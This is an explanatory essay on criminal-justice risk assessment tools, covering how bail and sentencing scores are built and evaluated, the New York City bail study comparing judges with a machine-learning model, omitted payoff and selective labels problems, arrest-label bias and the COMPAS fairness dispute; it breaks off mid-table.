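# Algorithmic prediction and the aims of judges: fairness, remorse, justice and how to recover what decision-makers want

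## What do judges decide, and what do risk scores predict?

A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, into a risk score, which is the estimated chance of a bad outcome. Many courts in the United States consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence people after conviction, and some parole boards use them when deciding whom to release from prison. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) traces statistical models in criminal justice back to the 1920s. The models predict events that later appear in official records, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges often have to decide more than how likely those events are. At sentencing, they have to work out what punishment the offender deserves, which no court database records.

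### Bail, sentence and parole

A defendant appears before a judge within a day or two of arrest. The judge can release the person on a promise to return (release on recognizance), attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand money as security, or refuse release. The judge knows the charge, any criminal record, and what the prosecutor and defence lawyer are asking for. Nobody has proved the charge yet, so the court may not punish the defendant. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, an October 2026 guide from the think tank R Street Institute, gives two examples of legitimate purposes for pretrial restrictions: getting the person back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public.

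New York law is narrower, and it matters here because the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm uses New York City bail cases. Under the bail statute, *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied* (New York State Senate), the judge determines whether the defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution" and chooses whatever control will reasonably assure a return to court. Judges may not set bail or detain anyone because the person seems dangerous. But they must consider a list of factors that includes any history of gun possession and whether the charge alleges serious harm. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) point out in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that some factors on the list may have no relationship to court attendance. A judge who has to consider guns and serious harm could easily end up weighing danger anyway.

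There is some evidence that this happens. Since 2020, New York judges have been unable to set bail in most misdemeanour and nonviolent felony cases, but they can still set it for nearly all violent felonies. *Bail Reform at Five Years* (Rempel, Lu and Monaghan, 2026) found that in 2024 New York City judges released on recognizance only 25% of people charged with violent felonies. Earlier research found that over 85% of people facing such charges attend every court date when released. Rempel and his co-authors suggest that judges may not have applied the flight-risk rule strictly. That is plausible, though judges might simply overestimate the risk of flight. The 85% figure also covers only people whom judges had already chosen to release.

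Sentencing comes after a conviction, and the options run from a fine through probation (freedom under supervision) to jail or prison. The judge passes the sentence, but 90 to 95% of convictions result from plea bargains, so prosecutors shape a lot of it. Lawyers usually list four aims of punishment:

- retribution, which means giving offenders what they deserve for the offence;
- deterrence, which means discouraging future crimes by the threat of punishment;
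- incapacitation, which means preventing crimes by locking up the person who would commit them;
- rehabilitation, which means changing the offender.

Judges also consider remorse. A forecast of rearrest is directly relevant to incapacitation and somewhat relevant to rehabilitation, but it is irrelevant to desert, the punishment an offence merits regardless of the risk of reoffending. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error of evaluating a decision that has several aims by the predicted outcome alone.

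Parole exists because many prison sentences have traditionally been ranges. Someone sentenced to four to seven years serves the four, and then a parole board, whose members are typically not judges, picks the release date. The board uses criteria similar to those for sentencing, but also considers the prisoner's behaviour in prison. Since the minimum term is over by then, risk arguably matters more than it did at sentencing, but desert and remorse still count. Parole boards have had less to do since the 1970s, when fixed sentences became more common.

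Risk forecasts therefore fit the judge's decision most closely at bail, especially under a law like New York's. This is a major reason researchers who study algorithms in criminal justice have concentrated on bail.

### How to build a tool

The builder begins by choosing a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. For bail, the builder usually follows state law and chooses missed court dates, new arrests or both. Tools for sentencing and parole typically predict some form of rearrest or reconviction. The builder also decides which facts the model may use, and collects past cases that record both those facts and the outcome.

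The builder next chooses a loss function, the rule that sets the penalty for each wrong prediction. In a common version, if the model gives a defendant a probability $p$ of missing court, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the defendant misses court and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the defendant appears. A defendant who misses court after the model gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, while one to whom the model gave 60% adds only 0.5. Training searches for the weights that minimize the total loss over all past cases. That total doesn't include the harm of detention, such as a job lost because of a needless week in jail. A careful builder then tests the model on cases held back from training, since a model can fit the quirks of its own data and do badly on new people.

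The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for bail decisions, is an example. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its builders gathered 1,515,051 cases from seven states and the federal courts. They kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, because a person who stays in jail cannot miss a court date. They selected nine factors from 960 candidates. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that minimises the loss described above. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on algorithms and judges, report that the builders rounded the odds ratios (how much each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome) to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

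The nine factors are age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full point tables, so anyone can score a case by hand. Take a 21-year-old charged with stealing a car, who has another case pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year:

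- **Failure to appear:** 1 point for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
- **New criminal arrest:** 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The total of 7 converts to 5 out of 6.
- **New violent arrest:** 1 point for the pending case and 1 for the conviction. The total of 2 is too low to raise the "violence flag".

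If the charge were armed robbery instead of car theft, the first two scores would stay the same. The third total would rise by 2 points to 4, just enough to raise the flag. This is the only way the seriousness of the charge affects the PSA, whereas at sentencing it would be one of the main considerations.

The label "failure to appear" covers only missed hearings to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" includes even a citation, and it depends on what the police notice as well as on what the defendant does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use missed court dates, which depend much less on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood.

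### Thresholds

A probability does not yet say what to do. Someone has to pick a threshold, the level of risk at which the decision switches from release to detention. Let the cost ratio $k$ be the number of needless detentions that a decision-maker would accept to avoid one harmful release. Detention then has the lower expected cost whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A judge who would accept up to four needless detentions to prevent one harmful release should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Data on defendants cannot determine $k$, the number of needless detentions worth accepting to prevent one harmful release.

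Places that use the PSA must write their own policy matching scores to release conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. New York City has its own tool, which predicts only whether people will return to court, and its thresholds are public. Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points for any of eight factors, such as recent warrants, pending cases or having no phone number. The table below comes from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), a reference card for courts updated in March.

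| Score | People per 100 who make every court date | Charges for which the agency recommends release on recognizance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 30 | none |
| 4–6 | 33 | none |
| 7–8 | 42 | none |
| 9–11 | 48 | none |
| 12–15 | 62 | misdemeanours |
| 16–18 | 72 | misdemeanours, nonviolent felonies |
| 19–20 | 83 | all three classes, including violent felonies |
| 21–22 | 89 | all three classes |
| 23–24 | 93 | all three classes |
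| 25 | 96 | all three classes |

Two people with a score of 17 have the same predicted chance of returning to court, 72%, but the agency recommends release on recognizance for the one charged with shoplifting and not for the one charged with a violent felony. The forecast cannot explain the difference. Working backwards through the formula gives a rough idea of the values behind it. For violent felonies, the agency stops recommending such release somewhere between a 17% and a 28% risk of a missed court date. This implies treating a missed date as about 2.6 to 4.9 times as bad as needless bail or supervision, which does not always mean jail. For misdemeanours, the agency stops between 38% and 52%, which implies a ratio of about 0.9 to 1.6. Goh and colleagues say the system assumes that judges will want more certainty before they release someone accused of violence. They also note that the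 record does not support this extra caution, since defendants accused of violent felonies return to court more reliably than other defendants.

### How well the tools predict

A false positive is someone whom the tool classes as high risk but who would have come to court and not been arrested. A false negative is someone classed as low risk who then misses court or is arrested. Lowering the threshold for high risk produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Counting correct predictions can mislead. If under 5% of people reoffend, a model that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

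Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC, which needs no threshold. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities are right, so that about one in ten people given a 10% risk go on to fail. If a well-calibrated tool halved all its estimates, its AUC would stay the same even though the estimates would now be too low. Anyone applying a threshold needs good calibration, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report it.

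Their review gives AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. For nine sentencing tools the range is 0.42 to 0.82, but it narrows to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, so the extremes probably come largely from small samples. New York City's tool does better than most, with an AUC of 0.796 on cases from 2022 and 2023. These forecasts are useful but not strong. If we pair one person who had the predicted outcome with one who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.64 ranks them in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

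*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts that use the PSA. In the lowest risk class for missed court dates, 90% of people appeared, compared with 48.5% in the highest, so the scores clearly help predict who will appear. But a judge who detained everyone in the highest class would have jailed nearly one person who would have appeared for every one who would not. The PSA was less accurate at predicting arrests for violence, which is probably what worries judges most.

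### Why most tools are simple, and where courts use them

Most of these tools just add up a short list of factors, though they are often discussed as artificial intelligence. COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts reoffending, draws on criminal history, substance use, family, employment and housing. R Street Institute (2023) notes that its maker does not disclose the specifics, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. The LSI-R, which dates from the 1990s, is among the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation. It grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, and its designers chose the formula's form themselves instead of learning it from data.

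Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. New York City's tool is arguably a second, because Ludwig and Mullainathan helped to fit it with machine learning before turning it into a points table that people could read. Machine learning does best on rich data such as images, audio and text, where it can find patterns that a weighted sum would miss. A criminal record can be summarized in a few numbers, and studies disagree on whether complex models predict reoffending from them any better than simple ones. Complex models are also harder to explain to a defendant.

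These simple tools are still spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties, including Los Angeles, Cook (Chicago) and Harris (Houston). Three of the listed counties have a 2026 start date. In New Mexico, 12 of the 13 judicial districts had adopted the PSA by December 2025. As of 2021, courts in 28 states used risk tools at sentencing, and in seven more states at least one county did.

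## Why can a more accurate prediction lead to a worse decision?

Suppose a court has one prison place left and two convicted offenders. A is 19, has a 50% chance of reoffending if left free, and bears little blame for the offence. B is 45, has a 30% chance of reoffending if left free, and bears heavy blame. The judge values an avoided reoffence at 10 and B's deserved punishment at 3.

| Offender | Risk | Value of preventing reoffending | Value of deserved punishment | Total |
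|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A court that ranked the two by risk would imprison A, for a payoff of 5, while a judge who took everything into account would imprison B, for a payoff of 6.

More generally, let the payoff from imprisoning person $i$ be

$$U_i = b\,r_i + v_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the person's risk, $b$ is the value of preventing a reoffence, and $v_i$ is everything else that the judge would gain or lose by imprisoning that person. A risk assessment tool estimates only $r_i$. The judge's own objective favours imprisoning A only if

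$$b\,(r_A - r_B) > v_B - v_A.$$

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 3. Ranking by risk would have given the right answer if B's punishment were worth less than 2, and always gives it when $v$ is the same for everybody.

Suppose the court's old, crude tool put both offenders at 40%. Their risk was the same, so the judge decided on desert and sent B to prison. The court then gets a better tool, which correctly puts A at 50% and B at 30%, and adopts a policy of imprisoning whoever scores higher. A now goes to prison, and the payoff drops from 6 to 5 even though the prediction has improved. The loss comes from the policy, because a judge who put the accurate figures into the full payoff function would still choose B, and would switch to A only if A's risk were above 60%. Better information about risk should not harm a decision-maker who weighs it properly against everything else.

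People who evaluate judges can make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher has data on risk and reoffending but none on culpability. The judge has imprisoned the defendant with a 30% risk of reoffending and freed the one with a 50% risk, so the expected number of reoffences is 0.5. Swapping the two would reduce it to 0.3. The researcher could truthfully report that an algorithm would cut reoffending by 40% without imprisoning more people, even though the swap would be worse by the judge's own objective.

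This is omitted payoff bias, a term from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, including Ludwig and Mullainathan. Much of the paper checks whether the bias could explain its main results, because they have the same form as the 40% claim above.

### An algorithm and the judges of New York City

The study covers arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 reached a judge who had to decide on release. Most of the others either ended at the first hearing or involved only a police ticket with a court date. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, then trained their model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 20%. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

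The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed court before, and assigns a risk to each final group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees. This can pick up combinations of facts that a points table would miss. The inputs were the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The label was failure to appear in court, in line with New York's bail law. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this label, so its claims about reducing crime in New York are strictly about missed court dates.

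The model's AUC was 0.707, no better than that of many simple tools. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this number is a poor guide to whether a model can improve decisions. That depends on how the model's ranking of defendants compares with the ranking implicit in the judges' decisions. Even an excellent model would add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly, while a weak one would help if they released people at random.

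Judges and the model differ most on people at high risk. The riskiest 1% of defendants had a predicted risk of 62.6%, and judges released 48.5% of them. Those released missed court 56.3% of the time, so the model was not far off. The judges may have seen something reassuring in court that the data lacked, but it didn't mean that these defendants were much less risky than predicted.

Logistic regression was worse than the boosted trees at identifying the riskiest 1% of people, and the groups the two models picked overlapped by only 30.6%. Of the people flagged only by the trees, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those flagged only by the regression. Overall, the trees' gains were about 25% larger than the regression's, though the regression also did better than the judges.

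None of this proves that the judges made mistakes. A judge who hates needless detention could set a very high risk threshold for detention and knowingly release people who will probably miss court. But if risk is all that matters, that judge should also release everyone with a lower risk. To find out whether judges do this, the researchers had to work around a gap in the data.

### The missing outcomes

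Researchers can observe whether a defendant comes to court only if a judge releases that person, and *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that released defendants are not a random sample. If judges make good use of information that isn't in the records, the defendants they detain will be riskier than released defendants with identical records.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with gang tattoos, which a judge can see and a dataset does not record. In a made-up example, 100 young defendants have the same record, and 20 of them have tattoos. If released, 60% of those with tattoos would miss court, compared with 10% of the rest. The judges detain all 20 with tattoos and release the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. A model trained on those releases would predict a 10% risk for everyone in the group. A researcher using it would expect 10 failures from releasing all 100, when the true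 number is 20.

Evaluating a new rule requires a guess only when the rule releases someone whom the judge detained. If it detains someone whom the judge released, the result is known, because a person in jail can't miss court. The first test therefore only added detentions.

It relies on judges being assigned to cases almost at random. Which judge hears a bail case in New York depends mostly on who is working in the courtroom that day. The researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found that within a group, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They used the 577 groups with at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges each. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Compared with that rate, the next fifth's was 6.6 percentage points lower and the strictest fifth's was 22.3 points lower.

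Since the judges see similar defendants, the extra people whom stricter judges detain show how judges rank risk. If judges ranked people as the model does, the second fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third came from that group, and the rest were spread across the whole risk range, including low-risk people.

The second fifth of judges detained an extra 6.6% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Had they started with the lenient judges' releases and detained people in order of predicted risk, the same number of detentions would have reduced missed dates by 20.1%. They could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction by detaining only an extra 2.8%. Averaged over all four stricter groups, following the model's order would have required about half as many extra detentions for the same reductions.

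The test assumes that the most lenient judges were not unusually good at using private information. If they were, some of the credit for the combined result belongs to them. The researchers checked this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been better at screening, these predictions should have been too low, but they were about right. This is good evidence that the judges were not ranking defendants by flight risk, or at least not doing it well.

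### The simulated gains

The researchers then simulated a more ambitious policy, in which the court ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the safest. This policy would release some people whom judges detained, so missing outcomes are again a problem. The researchers filled them in with the outcomes of released people who had similar records, using a separate part of the data so that errors in the ranking would not make its results look better.

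The final figures are in Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7% if the share of defendants in jail stayed the same, or the jailing rate would fall by up to 41.9%, from roughly 26% of defendants to 15%, if the number of missed dates stayed the same.

These numbers depend partly on guesses about whether detained people would have missed court if released. The researchers tested the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court. Under that assumption, 58.3% of the first gain and 44.2% of the second remain, which means either about 14% fewer missed dates or about 19% fewer people in jail. So the guesses affect the size of the gain but probably not whether there is one, because most of the improvement comes from detaining very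 risky people whom judges released, and their outcomes are in the data.

Full jails don't seem to explain why judges release risky people, since the results barely changed when the algorithm had to match the city's release rate in each three-month period. The main explanation also can't be that judges meant to detain risky people and set bail too low by mistake, because the riskiest 1% of people released without any bail missed court 59.2% of the time.

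The gains carried over to other places but were smaller. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, ranking by predicted risk would have cut bad outcomes by 18.8%, or jailing by 24.5%. A bad outcome here means a missed court date or a new arrest, because most of these places let judges consider public safety. The national data don't identify judges, so this replication lacks the check based on quasi-random assignment and relies more on the filled-in outcomes.

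These estimates all assume that judges follow the ranking every time. A real court could do better or worse than estimated, depending on how well judges overrode the ranking.

### Did the judges want something else?

Everything so far compares judges with an algorithm only on flight risk. If New York judges were also trying to prevent violence, even though the bail statute doesn't let them consider it, they might have been right to detain some people who would have come to court.

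Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't observe how much weight judges put on each kind of harm, so they used a comparison that doesn't depend on the weights. A judge might want to minimize $w_1y_1 + w_2y_2 + \dots$, where each $y$ is the rate of some bad outcome and each $w$ is its unknown weight. A new rule that lowers every $y$ while detaining the same number of people is better for any positive weights. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ranked defendants by predicted failure to appear and simulated what would happen to other outcomes.

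| Outcome | Change at the same jailing rate |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −24.7% |
| Any new arrest | −11.1% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | −15% |
| Arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

Every outcome improved, because people who miss court also tend to get arrested. Training the model on the most serious violent crimes instead would have cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3%, and would still have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did. A concern about violence therefore cannot justify those decisions.

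The second possibility was that judges accept somewhat more missed court dates to avoid jailing even more Black and Hispanic people. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges' decisions and would have made up 90.1% under the algorithm's ranking, a small difference given the sampling error. The researchers then ranked defendants within each group and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants who would be detained at the judges' numbers. This kept almost all of the reduction in missed dates. Even when they required the minority share of the jail population to be no higher than the share among all defendants, missed dates stayed below the judges' level.

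Matching the judges' racial mix is a fairly weak requirement, however. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the same kind of quasi-random assignment to study the judges themselves. A judge who released nearly everyone would reveal the average risk of each racial group, because almost no outcomes would be missing. No judge is that lenient, but Arnold and colleagues could estimate each group's average risk from the more lenient ones. These estimates let them separate differences in risk from differences in treatment. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of the release decisions. An algorithm that merely reproduced the judges' racial mix would preserve much of that disparate impact. The stricter constraints are more reassuring, although which kind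 of equality a court should want is a separate question.

Judges may have other aims that the data can't capture. A judge might hesitate to detain someone who would lose a job or leave children without a parent, but Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on employment or family, and their simulations treat every detention as equally harmful. Their only evidence about such aims is indirect. It comes from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which researchers randomly chose half of 16 judges to receive bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Over 1,920 cases, the judges with guidelines moved towards the recommended decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims correctly would have ignored the guidelines.

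This seems to be weak evidence that the original decisions were mistaken. A judge could follow official guidelines because doing so is easy to defend if something goes wrong, or because the judge assumes that whoever wrote them had already thought about jobs and families.

A similar doubt applies to the paper's finding about a "predicted judge". The researchers trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the same recorded facts, without data on whether defendants came to court. They then simulated detaining people in the order this model would. The predicted judge did better than the real ones, achieving roughly half the improvement available from the risk model. The researchers conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, is mostly noise. That is convincing for flight risk. But if a judge releases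 someone because of a sick child at home, the decision will look like noise in data on missed court dates, even though the judge may have made it deliberately.

In bail, the case is strong but not conclusive. The most obvious omitted aims can't explain the results. Any other unmeasured aim would have to explain why judges detain many low-risk people while releasing others who missed court more than half the time, and the law gives judges little room to pursue such an aim.

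### Why the argument stops at bail

Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose bail because its omitted payoffs are "specific and narrow in scope". At sentencing, by contrast, the data don't measure deterrence, retribution or remorse. They write that it would be "foolish" to conclude from a forecast of reoffending that an algorithm could improve sentencing.

The researchers' best test needs data on every outcome the judge cares about. For bail, they could check arrests, violent arrests and race one at a time. But the data doesn't record remorse, so nobody can check whether a new sentencing rule would account for it better or worse. In the example of A and B, the researcher who found a 40% reduction in reoffending had no way to discover the loss of 3 units of desert.

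They apply the same criticism to older research in psychology, which since the 1950s has repeatedly found that simple statistical rules predict better than experts do. Some of this research concerned hiring. A formula that predicts one measure of job performance better than a manager does may still choose worse employees if the manager also wanted people who would get on with their colleagues. The hiring studies also tended to look only at people who got the job, so they too had the selective labels problem.

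A judge's departure from a risk score is not always wise. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down their own predictions of reoffending for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants actually did was only about 0.2. So even if the judges were weighing other considerations, they were weighing them against a poor estimate of risk. Another study they cite found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, a factor that no theory of punishment includes.

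So a good forecast could still help as one input to sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues say this about both sentencing and parole. They claim only that being able to predict reoffending does not show that judges' decisions are bad.

### Arrest is not offending

The worked example assumed that the tool's risk figures were correct. But even on the one dimension it covers, a tool often doesn't predict what people care about. Courts want to prevent crimes, but most sentencing tools predict arrests or convictions.

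Let $r$ be the chance that a person reoffends, $c$ the chance that the police arrest a person who has reoffended, and $f$ the chance that they arrest a person who hasn't. Then

$$P(\text{arrest}) = r\,c + (1-r)\,f.$$

A model trained on arrests learns the left side of this equation. If $c$ were the same for everybody and false arrests never happened, this would do little harm, because the scores would be too low but would still rank people correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the police are more likely to arrest some groups than others for the same behaviour.

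Suppose the people in two groups each have a 40% chance of reoffending. The police catch 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 30% in the second, and they make no false arrests. The arrest rates are then 24% and 12%. A model that predicts these arrest rates exactly will rate the first group as twice as dangerous as the second, although they are equally dangerous. If the court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it will detain the whole first group and nobody from the second.

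A cruder model that couldn't tell the groups apart would give everyone 18%. It would predict arrests less accurately, but it would correctly treat the groups as posing the same risk, which is what matters here. This is a second way that better prediction can lead to a worse decision, and it can happen even if the judge cares only about crime. More data won't help, because it only brings the estimates closer to 24% and 12%. Testing the model on new cases won't reveal the problem, because the new cases use the same label. Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much either if other inputs, such as the number of past arrests, give it away.

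The size of the distortion is hard to estimate from police and court records alone, because they leave out crimes that never led to an arrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that African Americans make up 13% of the US population, 26% of people arrested and 33% of people in state prisons. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from differences in offending and how much from policing. Ludwig and Mullainathan call separating the two challenging, though they have little doubt that discrimination by the justice system explains some of the gap. The distortion is probably worst for minor offences, where officers have the most discretion over whether to arrest.

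This is another reason why the New York results are more reliable than those of a similar study of sentencing would be. A court knows whether a defendant turned up, but the additional checks on violence and the whole national replication rely on arrests, so any bias in the arrests affects them.

### Are these faults of construction?

Many critics think that no amount of care can fix this. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that risk tools will unquestionably make racial imbalance in prisons worse, and others say that data from a biased system can only produce a biased tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan disagree. They accept that many tools in use have done harm, but blame the people who built, bought and deployed them. They see training a model for accuracy alone, when society also wants fairness, as another case of omitted payoff bias, and they think builders can design for the missing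 aim once they recognize it.

Some of their repairs change the label, which is the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict. Builders can have it predict arrests for serious crimes, where officers have less discretion, or convictions instead of arrests. Both should help, but serious crimes are rarer and so harder to predict. Most convictions result from plea bargains, which depend on prosecutors, and Ludwig and Mullainathan cite evidence of racial bias in jury decisions.

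A more surprising proposal is to give the model each defendant's race. The proposal's example is a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A model that isn't given race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence. Suppose that people who really committed a past offence miss court 30% of the time and everyone else misses it 10% of the time. Among defendants with a past arrest, white defendants then have a 30% risk and minority defendants a 20% risk. If there are equal numbers of each, a model without race gives them all 25%, which is too high for minority defendants and too low for white defendants. A model that is given race can learn the correct figures. US discrimination law restricts this kind of fix because it was written with human prejudice in mind.

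Giving the model access to race works when the inputs are biased but the label is sound, as it more or less is for missed court dates. If the label is rearrest and the police keep making false arrests, a model that uses race will learn the biased arrest rates more precisely. In the example with arrest rates of 24% and 12%, it would give the wrong answer, so we would still need a better label.

They also note that several models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. A builder can choose the one that treats groups most equally, with little loss of accuracy.

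Their main practical example is New York City's release tool, which they helped build and the city introduced in November 2019. The tool it replaced recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%, and unlike the old one it was well calibrated for both groups. The narrower gap probably comes partly from the city's decision to recommend release for far more people, since a gap between groups tends to shrink when nearly everyone gets the same recommendation. The tool also predicts court attendance, so the problem with arrests doesn't apply to it. When judges used the tool, a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants reappeared in their decisions.

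Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that these fixable faults persist because incentives are weak. Vendors often know more about a tool than the agency buying it, and few tools are properly evaluated before courts start using them. Unlike a new drug, a risk assessment tool doesn't have to go through randomized trials first. Ludwig and Mullainathan still think algorithms are easier to repair than people, because an auditor with access to an algorithm can test it directly and change it. Researchers have needed elaborate experiments to detect bias in how employers read job applications, and two decades of publishing the results have changed little.

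They are probably right about selective labels, racial disparities and careless choices of label, all of which have at least partial remedies. Sentencing is harder. Their suggested remedy for omitted payoff bias there is to base the algorithm's design on a model of what the decision-maker wants. A builder can't do that by choosing a better column from the court's database, because the database doesn't record remorse or desert.

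## Which kinds of fairness pull against accurate prediction?

Court databases record neither fairness nor remorse, but researchers can calculate some kinds of fairness from the data. Judges and critics use "fairness" to mean at least three things: deciding like cases alike whichever judge hears them, treating racial and other groups equally, and giving each defendant a fair procedure. Only equal treatment of groups seriously conflicts with accurate prediction, and only under some definitions.

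Accurate prediction is quite compatible with consistency between judges. New York's strict and lenient judges released very different shares of similar defendants, whereas a formula gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded facts. But the score doesn't reflect any difference that isn't recorded, so two burglars with identical records get identical scores even if one planned the burglary and the other only kept watch. And decisions become more consistent only if judges respond to the scores in similar ways.

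A fair procedure includes an explanation of the decision, a chance to correct errors in the file and a right of appeal. Some people think it also requires a judge who looks at the individual. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) quotes Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, as saying that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice". A predictive model can't express any of these requirements, because they concern what a court does and not the properties of a set of predictions. But the choice of model can make them easier or harder to meet, since a defendant can check a points table but not a large set of boosted trees. In New York, logistic regression would have kept about four-fifths of the trees' gains, so the loss from using a more explainable model seems fairly modest.

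Equal treatment of groups is the easiest kind of fairness to write as an equation. Researchers have written several equations for it, and a tool usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. It compared the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with whether they faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it made different kinds of error. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely to be labelled low-risk.

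The article opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools, and who had prior convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse. This contrast is weak evidence of bias, since even a useful tool ranks many such pairs in the wrong order. The error rates over thousands of people are much better evidence.

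Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the journalists had used the wrong measure. Among defendants rated high risk, about the same share of each race reoffended, a property called predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the closely related ground of calibration, which compares reoffending rates at each score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. A judge could therefore take a 7 to mean about the same risk for a defendant of either race.

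ProPublica had also run a regression, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk prediction than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later behaviour. But this doesn't really answer Northpointe, because it still compares people with the same later behaviour, whereas Northpointe compared people with the same risk label.

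*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) uses "separation" for ProPublica's standard, equal error rates across groups, and "sufficiency" for Northpointe's, that a score should mean the same for every group. Machine-learning models typically satisfy sufficiency without special effort. ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations were both correct, and several researchers soon proved that COMPAS could not have met both standards.

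### Why a tool can't satisfy both standards

Take a well-calibrated tool with only two categories. Of the people it rates high risk, 60% reoffend, and of those it rates low risk, 10% do. In group A, half of all people reoffend, and in group B a fifth do. These overall shares are the base rates. For the figures to add up, the tool has to rate 80% of group A as high risk, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. By the same sum it rates only 20% of group B as high risk. Here is what happens to 1,000 people from each group:

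| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 480 | 120 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 320 | 80 |
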